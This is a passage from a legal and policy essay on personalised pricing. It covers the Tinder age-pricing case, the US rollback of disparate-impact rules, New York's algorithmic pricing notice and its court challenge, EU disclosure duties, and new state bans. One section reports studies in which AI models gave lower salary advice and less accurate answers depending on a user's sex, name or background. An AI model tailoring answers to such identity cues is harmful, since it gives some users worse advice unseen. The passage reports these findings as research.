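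The court did not object to price discrimination in itself. Tinder could charge different prices for a basic and a fuller version, or give a discount for paying several months in advance, because customers of any age could choose these options. Economists call this second-degree price discrimination, and it is generally safe under the Act. Third-degree price discrimination, which means charging different groups different prices, generally isn't safe if the groups are defined by a protected trait.

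The court decided only that the claim could go ahead, and the case never went to trial. Tinder agreed to pay $60.5 million to settle it, and a judge gave final approval in June 2026 (Mealey's, *$60M Settlement Of Tinder Age Bias Class Claims Gets Final Approval*, 2026). About 268,000 users had allegedly overpaid by a total of about $16.1 million, or roughly $60 each, according to Top Class Actions (2026).

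A pricing model with hundreds of inputs is a harder case than Tinder's price list. If age is an input and raises the price for an otherwise identical customer, the court's objection still seems to apply. If the software never receives anyone's age but infers something close to it from music tastes and phone settings, the customer's claim is harder to win, because California's Supreme Court held in *Harris* (1991) that the Unruh Act generally requires intentional discrimination.

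In Europe, the dispute over Tinder's prices was mainly about transparency. Consumer authorities led by Sweden and the Netherlands found that Tinder had given younger users lower prices until April 2022 without telling people. They also found that it had used automated tools to identify users who seemed unwilling to pay the standard price and offer them discounts. In March 2024 the Commission announced that Tinder had promised to disclose personalised discounts and not to reintroduce age-based prices without telling users. That promise would let Tinder charge older Europeans more if it told them, whereas under *Candelore* disclosure would be no defence.

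### The retreat from disparate impact

Federal policy in the United States now leaves people with much less protection against proxies. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The main changes since then, most of which the law firm Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* describes, are these:

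- December 2025: the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The health department followed with its own rule in 2026, the subject of KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).
- July 2026: a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took effect that ends disparate-impact liability under its credit regulation. The old test had been there since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.
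- August 2026: the FTC announced that it would bring no more disparate-impact claims of any kind.

The housing department's proposal to remove its own disparate-impact framework was still pending in late summer. Even if it succeeds, an agency can't overrule the Supreme Court, which held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that the biggest changes are therefore in credit unconnected with housing, such as credit cards and personal loans.

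The FTC argues that almost every policy affects some groups more than others, and that companies afraid of being sued will start making decisions by race to even out their results. The second point raises a real tension, but the agency's alternative of looking for intent works badly for software. If a pricing model has learned from sales data to charge more in minority districts, there may be no email in which anyone proposed doing so.

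The FTC also decided that its general power over unfair practices does not cover discrimination, intentional or not. It had used that power against several car dealers between 2022 and 2024, but no court ruled on those cases. The new reading is plausible because the statute names no protected groups. But the earlier reading was the only federal legal theory broad enough to cover biased prices, or biased AI answers, in almost any industry.

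The law here is still unsettled. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group sued to overturn the credit rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Fourteen state attorneys general have said they will keep enforcing civil-rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block it, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

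Newer state laws that forbid grocers to set prices from personal data also forbid them to use data about race or sex. A shopper who relies on such a law need not prove which trait raised the price or that anyone intended to discriminate. But the bans in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey concern groceries. New York's disclosure law covers more kinds of seller but does not stop them from charging personalised prices. A price that breaks civil-rights law remains unlawful even if the seller discloses it.

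### Do AI answers depend on who is asking?

The most detailed evidence concerns advice about pay. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports the results of 86,000 queries in which job candidates had the same qualifications but differed in sex. In the first of two studies, the prompts resembled real requests for negotiation advice and stated whether the user was a man or a woman. Men were advised to ask for $2,408 more than women on average, and 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women.

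The second study used only first names and pronouns to indicate sex, and tested four models 20,000 times each. All four recommended higher salaries for men, with differences ranging from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. Remote work and parental leave tended to rank higher for women, and company shares and help with relocation ranked higher for men. The prompts did not mention children or what the candidate wanted.

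To check whether these differences followed stereotypes, Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each of the 25 items with a breadwinner or a carer. The models' priorities correlated strongly with these ratings (0.71), in the stereotypical direction. This is good evidence of unequal advice, but not of unequal pay, because no real candidate acted on the advice. The study used only stereotypically white names, and newer models may behave differently.

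Other research found the opposite pattern in salaries. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested models with text whose wording hinted at the writer's identity. The models recommended higher salaries for women than for men, and lower salaries for non-white applicants. They also applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities who reported the same symptoms. Their answers to factual questions about politics were more likely to fit a conservative outlook when the person asking was older, and a liberal one when the person was younger.

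Studies may disagree partly because they signal the user's identity in different ways. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared names, conversation histories and explicit statements about the user, and found that the measured gaps depended on both the cue and the task. Explicit statements in the user's message had a strong effect, perhaps because the model treats them as a request for a personalised answer. It would therefore be unwise to conclude that AI systems favour men or women in general. The only finding common to the studies is that identity can change the answer when it shouldn't.

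Stored memory can have the same effect. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested how well models understood emotional situations when given a profile of the user. The profile significantly changed the performance of 11 of the 15 models, and accuracy differed between demographic groups. Concern about accuracy predates these memory features. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reported that three leading models of the time gave less accurate and less truthful answers, and had more trouble with refusals, when users had weaker English, had less education or came from outside the United States.

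An individual user would find any of this hard to notice. Two shoppers can compare receipts, but a model may give the same person different salary figures on the same afternoon, so the user can't tell from one low figure why it was low. The same is true of Instacart's random price tests. Born and colleagues needed thousands of repetitions to separate the effect of sex from chance.

### Which laws reach free advice?

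Suppose an assistant tells a woman to ask for a salary of $90,000 and an equally qualified man to ask for $95,000. Both get an answer, and neither pays for it. Several laws could still apply, depending on who provides the assistant and what it is for.

| Law | Free AI advice it might cover | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender's assistant discussing a loan | Federal agencies now require intent |
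| US Fair Housing Act | A letting agent's assistant describing available flats | Covers housing only |
| Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act | An assistant that matches people with employers | A general chatbot does not find people jobs |
| Section 1981 | Any assistant whose terms of use form a contract | Covers race, not sex, and requires intent |
| California's Unruh Act | Any business's assistant | Generally requires intent |
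| EU race and sex directives | Assistants offered to the public | A court must find the advice less favourable |

Housing law provides the best American precedent. In *Havens Realty* (1982), a Black woman and a white man, both testers with no intention of renting, asked the same company about flats. The company allegedly told her that nothing was available and told him about vacancies. The Supreme Court held that she could sue because the Fair Housing Act gives people a right to truthful information about available housing. The false information was itself the injury, even though she had lost no money. But no federal statute creates a similar right for advice in general.

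In employment law, Title VII covers employment agencies whether or not anyone pays them, so a recruitment site could not escape it by making its assistant free. But ChatGPT probably doesn't count as an employment agency when it gives tips on salary negotiation. In credit law, the closest rule was the old ban on discouraging people from applying for loans, which could have covered a chatbot that talked some customers out of applying. Rouzer notes that the CFPB's 2026 rule narrows that protection.

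California's Unruh Act looks more promising because it covers every kind of business and does not require the customer to pay. It also sets minimum damages of $4,000, so a user would not have to prove how much the bad advice cost. Intent is harder to show than in the Tinder case, where somebody decided to charge people over 30 more. If a model has learned a stereotype from its training data, the developer can say that nobody decided to treat users differently. A user could answer that changing a name from male to female changed the advice, so the system did treat her differently because of her sex. American courts would have to decide whether that is enough, and whether it matters that the developer knew about the problem and released the model anyway.

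European law does not require a complainant to prove intent. It also matters little that the user pays nothing, because the Court of Justice has accepted in other contexts that a service funded by advertisers can count as provided for payment. Once a complainant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the provider has to prove that there was none. Results like those of Born and colleagues could help a complainant establish such facts. However, the sex equality directive for goods and services excludes media content, and a provider might argue that this exclusion covers AI answers. Separate EU employment directives, one of which covers age, forbid discrimination in access to "vocational guidance", which could describe career advice from a chatbot.

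Two cases about online advertising suggest that choosing who sees free information can be discriminatory. In 2022 Meta settled a US government claim that its system for choosing who saw housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other traits. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding, found that Facebook discriminated by sex in showing job adverts. Users paid nothing in either case, but both concerned access to homes or jobs, where the law already gave people specific rights.

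Outside those fields, an ordinary damages claim is difficult even if the user can prove that she got worse advice because of her sex, because her loss is hard to prove. A court can calculate what an older Tinder user lost by subtracting one monthly price from another. To calculate what the woman lost through the salary advice, it would need to know what she would otherwise have asked for and what the employer would have agreed to pay. If she ignored the advice, she may have lost nothing. The same is true of a parent who receives a vaguer medical answer but sees a doctor anyway.

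### When a different answer is better

Some answers ought to depend on who is asking. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended starting dose of common forms of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women, because their bodies clear it more slowly. An assistant that gave men and women the same figure would treat one group badly. EU law can allow it to give them different doses, because direct discrimination only arises between people in a comparable situation, and men and women taking zolpidem are not in one.

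Such adjustments in medicine can also go wrong. For years, American laboratories used a formula that reported better kidney function for Black patients than for others with the same test result, which could delay their treatment. Specialist societies recommended dropping the adjustment in 2021. An assistant trained on older medical texts might repeat the adjustment while its developer believed it was giving a more accurate, personalised answer.

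Users seem to judge personalisation by its relevance. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of software development with 20 participants, people liked ChatGPT's use of their background when it helped with the task and disliked it when details from unrelated conversations appeared. This evidence is modest, and we can learn little from it about changes users can't see, such as a salary figure lowered because of the user's name.

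Salary advice is a harder case than dosage because sex does affect how negotiations go. Earlier experiments by Bowles and others found that people sometimes penalise women more than men for asking for higher pay. An adviser might reasonably mention this to a woman. But quietly giving her a lower target takes the decision away from her and relies on the kind of group average the court rejected in *Candelore*.

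That court suggested that Tinder offer everyone the same options and let them choose, which would also work for an assistant. An assistant could list parental leave, company shares and remote work for every candidate, then ask which matter most. The advice would then depend on what the person wants rather than on their first name. There would also be no need to correct the model's answers by group, which the FTC suggests may itself deceive users if done to avoid disparate impact.

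## When must a seller say that a price is personalised?

A shop that charges new parents $28 for a thermometer and everyone else $20 may not be breaking any discrimination law, but it may still have to tell the parents that their price depends on their data. In the United States, this duty comes from a general ban on deceptive and unfair business practices, and New York also has a statute that specifically requires disclosure. EU law has required a notice for most online sales since 2022. None of these rules requires the shop to reveal what the thermometer would have cost without the data, which is probably what the parents would most like to know.

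### When silence is deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, the FTC has to show three things:

1. The seller said, did or left out something in a way that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances could draw the wrong conclusion.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

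The agency does not have to show that the seller meant to mislead anyone.

In the policy statement it proposed on 19 August 2026, the FTC applied this test to sellers who say nothing. In its view, someone who opens a product page reasonably expects to see the same price as anyone else, so a shop that doesn't say the price is personalised misleads them. The omission is material because a buyer who knew could, for example, browse privately, go to a shop that charges everyone the same, or not buy.

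A seller can also mislead people about why their price is different. The FTC gives the example of customers who believe they are getting a discount for past purchases, when the shop has raised their price because of their disposable income or what they buy elsewhere.

The weak point in this reasoning is that it depends on what buyers expect. Buyers don't expect a uniform price for car insurance, so an insurer that personalises its premiums does not mislead them by failing to mention it. Expectations can also change. If personalised prices become common and well known, a grocer could argue that its silence is not deceptive because reasonable shoppers no longer assume that everyone pays the same. The FTC would then need evidence of what shoppers do assume.

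### When silence is unfair

The FTC can also act against an unfair practice, even if it misleads nobody. Under the statute, the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The agency may treat established public policy as evidence of unfairness, but not as the main reason for finding a practice unfair.

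The FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. If 10,000 parents each pay an extra $8, they lose $80,000 in total. They can't avoid a surcharge they don't know about, or correct the data behind it. Someone who once ordered infant formula for a friend might keep paying the new-parent price for months.

On the last part of the test, the FTC argues that sellers could deliver any benefits of personalised pricing without hiding it, so the agency is weighing only the benefits of secrecy. Dubé and Misra's study of ZipRecruiter found that most customers could pay less under personalised prices than under the most profitable single price. On the FTC's approach, a seller could not use a finding like that to justify hiding that its prices are personalised.

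The argument depends on sellers continuing to personalise prices once they have to disclose it, and some might stop. If customers disliked the notices so much that a shop went back to one price for everyone, people who had been getting lower prices would lose them, and that loss should count against requiring disclosure.

### What the FTC wants sellers to disclose

The FTC lists seven situations in which a personalised price would raise legal concerns if the seller did not disclose it properly. They include these:

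- A grocery chain charges a delivery customer more for milk because its data show that several children live in the household.
- A hotel charges more because it infers that a guest is travelling to a funeral.
- A ride-hailing company charges more because the passenger has no competitor's app on their phone.
- A ride-hailing company charges more for a trip to a medical facility because data suggest that the passenger has a life-threatening emergency.
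- A retailer charges more for security cameras because court filings show that the customer was recently the victim of a crime.
- A retailer raises a price on its website for someone who is already in its shop or car park.

The FTC offers these examples for discussion, not as rulings. In most of them, the seller looks for signs that the customer has an urgent need or few alternatives, rather than signs of wealth. The car park example resembles a real complaint. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a California case alleging, among other things, that its app showed higher prices once a customer entered a shop.

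According to the FTC, a proper notice tells the buyer clearly and conspicuously that the price is personalised, on what basis, and what types of data the seller used. Telling customers that they have a "specially selected" price would probably be misleading, because it leaves out the important facts and sounds like a favour. The agency would probably accept a notice that the price reflects the customer's willingness to pay, estimated from earlier purchases at the same retailer through the same account, if the notice was accurate and complete.

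For the thermometer, such a notice might read, "We set this price by estimating the most you would pay, using your past orders and your postcode." A marketing department would probably reject that sentence. A demanding notice requirement may therefore work partly by making sellers drop practices they would be embarrassed to describe.

The FTC modelled its proposal partly on credit law. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that charges someone more because of a consumer report must tell them, and they can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. Under the FTC's proposal, a shopper who learns that a price reflects "past orders" would have no equivalent right to see and correct the record.

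The agency left open whether some personalised prices are unfair even when the seller discloses everything. A passenger having a heart attack, for example, can read a clear notice and still have no reasonable way to avoid the higher fare, so the price might well fail the unfairness test. EPIC, a privacy group, and consumer organisations have asked the FTC to treat surveillance pricing as an unfair practice. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026), the think tank Center for American Progress also calls for the agency to go beyond disclosure and limit harmful uses of personal data. Some states have already banned certain personalised prices.

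The FTC voted 2–0 to seek public comments on the statement for 30 days after its publication in the Federal Register. The agency does not appear to have issued a final version. Even a final statement would not bind sellers or courts, because the agency would still have to prove in each case that the seller had broken an existing law.

### New York's eleven words

New York does not ask what buyers expect. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, passed in May 2025 as part of the state budget, requires sellers to display a fixed sentence next to any price that an algorithm has set using the consumer's personal data:

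> THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA

The Act defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or device. The seller doesn't need to know the customer's name, so charging more to people with the latest phone would count. The notice must appear in the same medium as the price, at the same time and on or near it, in wording that the average consumer can easily see and understand.

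The Act exempts insurers and many financial institutions, which have their own regulators. A taxi or ride-hailing company may use a passenger's location to calculate a fare from distance and time without showing the notice, but it must show the notice if it also uses the location to guess how badly the passenger needs a ride. A seller also doesn't need to show the notice when it offers an existing subscriber a price below the one in the subscription contract.

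Otherwise, personalised discounts need the notice too. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, gives the example of a restaurant that texts a passer-by an offer of 10% off soup and a sandwich. The restaurant has used a phone number and a precise location, so the offer needs the notice even though the customer can only gain from it. Individual discounts for members of a loyalty scheme can also need the notice.

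Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first send the seller a letter that identifies the violation and sets a deadline for correcting it. If the seller misses the deadline, a court can order it to comply and impose a penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation, even without proof that anyone lost money. A seller that corrects the problem in time therefore risks little under this Act. But a large website that ignored the letter could owe a large sum if a court counted each missing notice as a separate violation.

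The sentence that the Act requires would probably not satisfy the FTC. Buyers would learn from it that the price is personalised, but not whether the algorithm was estimating their willingness to pay or rewarding their loyalty. They also would not learn what data was used, because "personal data" could mean a postcode or a medical history. To follow both the Act and the FTC's proposal, a retailer would have to add its own explanation.

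The Act could apply to some AI assistants. If a shop's chatbot quotes a customer a personalised price, the notice has to appear in the chat, not just in the website's terms. But if the chatbot uses the customer's data to recommend the $28 thermometer instead of the $20 one, and everyone pays the same for each model, the shop does not have to give notice, because it has not used the data to set a price.

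### Can a state make shops print the sentence?

In July 2025, a retail trade association sued to stop the Act, arguing that it violated the First Amendment's free-speech protections by forcing shops to print the government's message. Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the case on 8 October 2025, and the Act took effect on 10 November. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) reproduces the main parts of his opinion.

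Much depended on which legal test applied. A state that restricts what a business may say in its advertising must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial public interest and is not excessive. A more lenient test applies when the state only requires a business to disclose facts. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what a business is selling. The requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Court reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because it informs consumers, so a seller has little claim to protection for withholding facts from them.

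Rakoff found that the New York sentence was factual because the Act requires it only when it is true. The retailers replied that a true statement can still mislead. They relied on *Wheat Growers* (2023), in which another federal appeals court rejected a warning that the weedkiller glyphosate was "known" to cause cancer. That court reasoned that ordinary readers would not understand the legal meaning of "known". But the retailers could not point to a word in the New York sentence that was false in its ordinary sense, and Rakoff regarded their predictions of how customers would react as speculation.

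He also found the sentence uncontroversial. A shop that uses personalised pricing can hardly dispute that it does, even if people disagree about whether the practice is good. An earlier decision had let New York City make restaurants print calorie counts, although the restaurants did not want to suggest that calories mattered more than other nutritional facts.

The retailers' remaining objection was that the notice served no real purpose and took up valuable screen space. In a 1996 case about milk, the federal appeals court for New York had held that "consumer curiosity" could not justify a label about a production method with no discernible effect on the product. Rakoff thought prices were different because they are part of the deal itself and because shoppers would not otherwise know that theirs was personalised. As for space, the Act requires one sentence, in any easily readable font.

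On appeal, the National Retail Federation (2026) has disputed almost every step of this reasoning. It argues that customers will think the algorithm has calculated the most they would pay, when the federation's members generally use data to offer discounts. It also argues that people associate "personal data" with medical records and social security numbers, although the shop may know only their past purchases there. The federation illustrates how a true statement can carry a message by imagining a law that forces farmers to label their vegetables "not harvested by American labor".

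The federation's most persuasive argument is that Judge Rakoff ended the case too early. How ordinary people read the sentence is a question of fact, and the federation says it could produce consumer surveys on it. Rakoff dismissed the claim before either side had presented such evidence. The federation's argument that shops only give discounts is less convincing because, as Rakoff pointed out, a shop that cuts the price for only some customers is charging people different prices for the same thing.

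According to MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law*, New York responds that retailers are free to explain how they set a price and what data they used. The state also argues that the notice helps people check whether a price is fair and control how their data is used. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which supports the retailers, lists the appeal as pending.

The same appeals court has since struck down another disclosure law. According to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026), New York City had required DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats to give restaurants their customers' names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. On 5 August 2026, three judges unanimously held that this violated the First Amendment because the law made the companies disclose information about their customers, not just about their own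 services. That distinction should help the state defend its pricing law, since the notice describes how a seller set its own price and reveals nothing about the customer to anyone else.

The outcome will matter beyond New York. Benesch's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Survives First Amendment Challenge* (2025) reports at least 50 bills on algorithmic pricing in 24 state legislatures in 2025. In *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (2026), Devlin expects further constitutional argument over personalised pricing laws.

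### The shorter European notice

Since 28 May 2022, Article 6(1)(ea) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required traders to tell consumers, before a contract binds them, if "the price was personalised on the basis of automated decision-making". The legislators explained that traders can use profiling to assess consumers' purchasing power, and that consumers should be able to take this into account when deciding whether to buy.

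The duty covers contracts made at a distance, such as online orders, and contracts made away from the trader's premises, such as doorstep sales. It does not cover ordinary purchases in a shop. It also excludes passenger transport, healthcare and gambling, so an airline that personalised its fares would not have to disclose that under this article. The duty does not apply to dynamic prices that change for everyone with demand.

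The notice need not reveal what data the trader used, why it used them, or whether the consumer is paying more or less than others. The directive also leaves some doubt about what counts as automated decision-making. If software suggests a price of $28 and an employee clicks to approve it, the trader might argue that a person made the decision. The argument would be weak if the employee approves a thousand prices an hour, but the directive does not settle the matter.

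A trader must say clearly and comprehensibly that a price is personalised, but not necessarily beside the price. The directive requires some facts, including the total price, to appear prominently just before the consumer places an order, but the fact that the price is personalised is not one of them.

Another EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, can fill some of these gaps. Article 7 prohibits misleading omissions. A trader makes one by leaving out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change the consumer's decision. Hiding the information or providing it too late can also count. This rule is close to the American deception test, and it applies in shops as well as online. A parent could argue that she would have bought the thermometer elsewhere if she had known that its price depended on her having a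 baby.

| | FTC proposal | New York Act | EU Consumer Rights Directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the duty applies | Buyers reasonably expect a uniform price | An algorithm uses personal data to set the price | Automated decision-making personalises the price in an online or other distance sale, or away from the trader's premises |
| What to disclose | The fact, the basis and the types of data | One fixed sentence | The fact |
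| Where | Somewhere clear and conspicuous | On or near the price | Anywhere clear, before the contract binds the buyer |
| Who enforces it | The FTC, case by case | The state attorney general | National authorities and courts |

None of these notices would tell a shopper that a retailer had put the expensive thermometers at the top of the list. A separate EU rule requires online marketplaces to disclose the main factors that determine how they rank search results.

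### Do people react to a notice?

Buyers can only react to a notice they see. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visits to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. A trader that mentions personalised prices only in its terms and conditions will therefore inform almost nobody.

More prominent notices may not work much better. In laboratory experiments that the OECD published in 2021, disclosures had only a limited effect on whether consumers in Ireland and Chile recognised and understood personalised pricing, and no significant effect on what they bought. People may behave differently when they spend their own money at home, but these experiments are the closest evidence we have on notices like the European one.

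The lack of a reaction does not mean that people approve. When Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed 1,233 Dutch people, and later another 1,202, a large majority thought that online price discrimination was unfair and should be banned. The FTC cites experiments by Priester and colleagues (2020) in which people judged prices set for individuals from personal information to be less fair than prices set for broader groups. So a notice that people understood would probably make many of them think worse of the seller, though they would not necessarily shop elsewhere.

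People react when they find out how much others paid. In 2000, Amazon customers compared notes online and discovered that the company was charging them different prices for the same DVDs. Amazon said the differences were random and did not depend on who the customers were, but it apologised and refunded 6,896 people an average of $3.10 each.

An experiment on the ticket website StubHub also suggests that figures change behaviour. The company showed some users the full price from the start and others the fees only at checkout. Those who saw the fees late spent about 21% more. The experiment concerned fees rather than personalised prices, so the comparison is loose. But in both cases people saw a number, whereas a shopper who reads the New York sentence has nothing to compare the price with. A useful test would show some shoppers that sentence alone and others the sentence plus the price most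 customers pay.

### Too many notices, and no baseline

If the law is broad and its limits are uncertain, the cheapest way for a seller to comply is to put the notice on everything. Data Protection Report expects many companies to do so in New York whenever they are unsure whether the Act applies. California's warnings about chemicals that cause cancer have for decades appeared in so many places that people have learned to ignore them. Overuse would also weaken part of Rakoff's reasoning. He called the notice necessarily accurate because the law requires it only when it is true, but a shop that prints it everywhere will sometimes make a false statement about its own prices.

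Supporters of notices can reply that a seller who charges everyone the same price doesn't need one. The FTC's version would also be harder to reuse for every price, because each notice has to name the actual basis and types of data. That would make the notices more informative, but also longer and more expensive to write. A shop with 50 pricing models might describe them all so vaguely that readers learn nothing.

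Retailers also object that the law discourages discounts. A shop that charges everyone $28 needs no notice, while a competitor that charges $28 and emails some people an $8 coupon has to print one that may alarm them. The federation suggests requiring a notice only when sellers use certain kinds of data to raise prices. Sellers could easily get round this. The shop could set the official price at $28 and send the coupon to everyone except new parents, who would still pay $8 more than other people, and it could say that it had never raised a price.

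New York's broader rule may not solve this either. The customers with coupons would see the notice, because the shop used their data to give them a discount, while the parents would see the ordinary price of $28. The state could argue that an algorithm had also used the parents' data in denying them a discount, but the shop would answer that $28 was simply its list price. If the shop won that argument, the parents would not get the notice, even though they were the ones who lost from personalisation.

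A baseline is missing, namely the price the customer would have paid without personalisation. That price is often unknown, because a shop that had to charge everyone the same might choose neither $20 nor $28. A notice could instead give the median price that other customers paid for the same product over the previous month, which the shop can look up.

Such comparisons have precedents. In the EU, a shop that announces a general price reduction must show the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days, although this does not normally apply to individual coupons. In the United States, a lender that uses a credit report to offer someone materially worse terms than a substantial proportion of its other customers must tell that person so. An exception lets lenders send every applicant a notice with their credit score instead, which many lenders find easier than working out who received worse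 terms.

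## Which personalised prices are forbidden even when disclosed?

A parent who reads that an algorithm used her data to price a thermometer at $28 must still pay $28 or shop elsewhere. In 2026 three American states and the city of Seattle banned some personalised prices even when the seller discloses them. The European Commission has proposed a much narrower ban that would protect only children and vulnerable adults. Data-protection law in the EU and China also gives people a limited right to refuse automated decisions.

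### Where the American bans stand

Of the three state bans, only Maryland's is already in force. The table also includes bills that legislators have passed or debated.

| Place | Status in early December 2026 | Sellers covered | Goods covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maryland | In force since 1 October 2026 | Large food shops and delivery services | Food exempt from sales tax |
| Connecticut | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 | Retail sellers and food delivery services | Consumer goods and services |
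| New Jersey | Takes effect on 1 August 2027 | Anyone selling groceries | Food, household and health products |
| Seattle | Mayor has signed it | Grocery retailers | Groceries |
| New York City | Passed on 12 November, awaiting the mayor's signature at last report | Businesses in general | Not limited to groceries |
| New York State | Passed in June, still unsigned in mid-November | Businesses in general | Goods and services in general |
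| California (AB 2564) | Apparently not enacted | Retailers in general | Not limited to groceries |

Under Seattle's ban, grocers must post prices clearly and make them equally available to everyone (Wixey, 2026, *Seattle City Council passes ban on AI grocery 'surveillance pricing'*). The council approved it by 7 votes to 2 (KIRO 7, 2026, *City of Seattle votes to ban grocery retailers from using personal data*), and the mayor signed it on 5 October (Lynch, 2026, *Seattle Mayor Wilson signs first-of-its-kind grocery pricing law*).

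*NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that New York City's council voted 44–5 for a ban that covers much more than groceries. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote, but EPIC was still urging him to sign the bill (*New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*). Under the city's charter, a bill also becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days.

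New York's state legislature had already passed the similar One Fair Price Act in June. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by 13 November, and Smalley reports that advocates fear she will have it weakened even if she signs it.

California's AB 2564 does not seem to have become law, since Smalley's November list of states with bans does not include California. The bill was still before the legislature late in the session, according to CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline*, and the governor's deadline for signing bills passed on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). It would have covered all retailers, with penalties of up to $12,500 per violation and triple that for intentional conduct.

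### What each ban covers

Maryland's ban is the narrowest of the state laws. It applies only to food exempt from sales tax, sold by shops of at least 15,000 square feet (about 1,400 square metres) or by delivery services. A supermarket may not use a mother's data to charge her more for baby food, but it may do so for a thermometer, and a corner shop may do so for both.

New Jersey's list of groceries includes paper goods, cleaning products, pet food, and health and beauty products, so it may well cover the thermometer. The original bill covered goods and services in general before legislators narrowed it, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting 'Surveillance' Pricing for Groceries* (2026).

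Connecticut's ban applies to retail sellers "including but not limited to food establishments", according to Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Enacts Omnibus Privacy Law*, although news reports often describe it as another grocery ban. Other businesses may still use personal data to raise a price if they display a notice disclosing the increase.

New York's One Fair Price Act would cover almost the whole economy. It would also ban businesses from collecting, selling or sharing personal data for surveillance pricing, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act*. That could make the firms that supply pricing tools liable as well as the shops that use them.

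Enforcement differs as much as coverage. In Maryland, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a seller that corrects a violation within 45 days of a notice pays no penalty. Otherwise, the fine can reach $10,000 per violation and $25,000 for repeats. The attorney general's office expected to need one more lawyer and one technologist, at about $325,000 a year. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services was not convinced the extra staff would be necessary, because nobody yet knows how many sellers will break the law.

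New Jersey is the first state to let shoppers sue, including in class actions, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). Few people would hire a lawyer over a surcharge of a few dollars, but a class action can combine thousands of such claims, and New Jersey's consumer-fraud law can triple the damages.

### Higher than what?

Maryland forbids sellers from using personal data to set a higher price, but the law does not define the baseline price. Consumer Reports objects that, without a baseline, a shop can market every price as a discount. The group makes a similar criticism of Connecticut, where a business might raise its list prices and then offer personalised discounts based on how much it thinks each customer is willing to pay.

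Without a baseline price, a shop can send coupons to everyone except new parents and still truthfully say that it never raised a price.

New Jersey restricts discounts as well as price rises. A discount must be a genuine reduction from a recent regular public price, so a shop cannot invent a high list price and discount it the same day. The shop must also offer the discount either uniformly to a broad group, such as teachers or veterans, under published rules, or through an opt-in loyalty scheme with uniform terms. A coupon that secretly excludes new parents would fail the second requirement, even if the list price had been the same for months.

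The two conditions prevent different abuses. Requiring list prices to be genuine stops false discounts, but a shop can still decide in secret who gets the real ones unless its terms must also be uniform. Uniform terms alone would still let the shop inflate the list price to make a discount look generous. Maryland's exception for temporary discounts includes neither condition.

Many people who receive personal coupons have less money or need more persuading to buy, and a ban on personal discounts would also make some of them pay full price. New Jersey's rule lets a shop lower the price for all pensioners, but not for one pensioner because it infers from her data that she has stopped buying fruit. Legislators may reasonably accept that loss, since a shop has no particular reason to send discounts to the people who need them most.

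### Traits the customer offers and traits the seller infers

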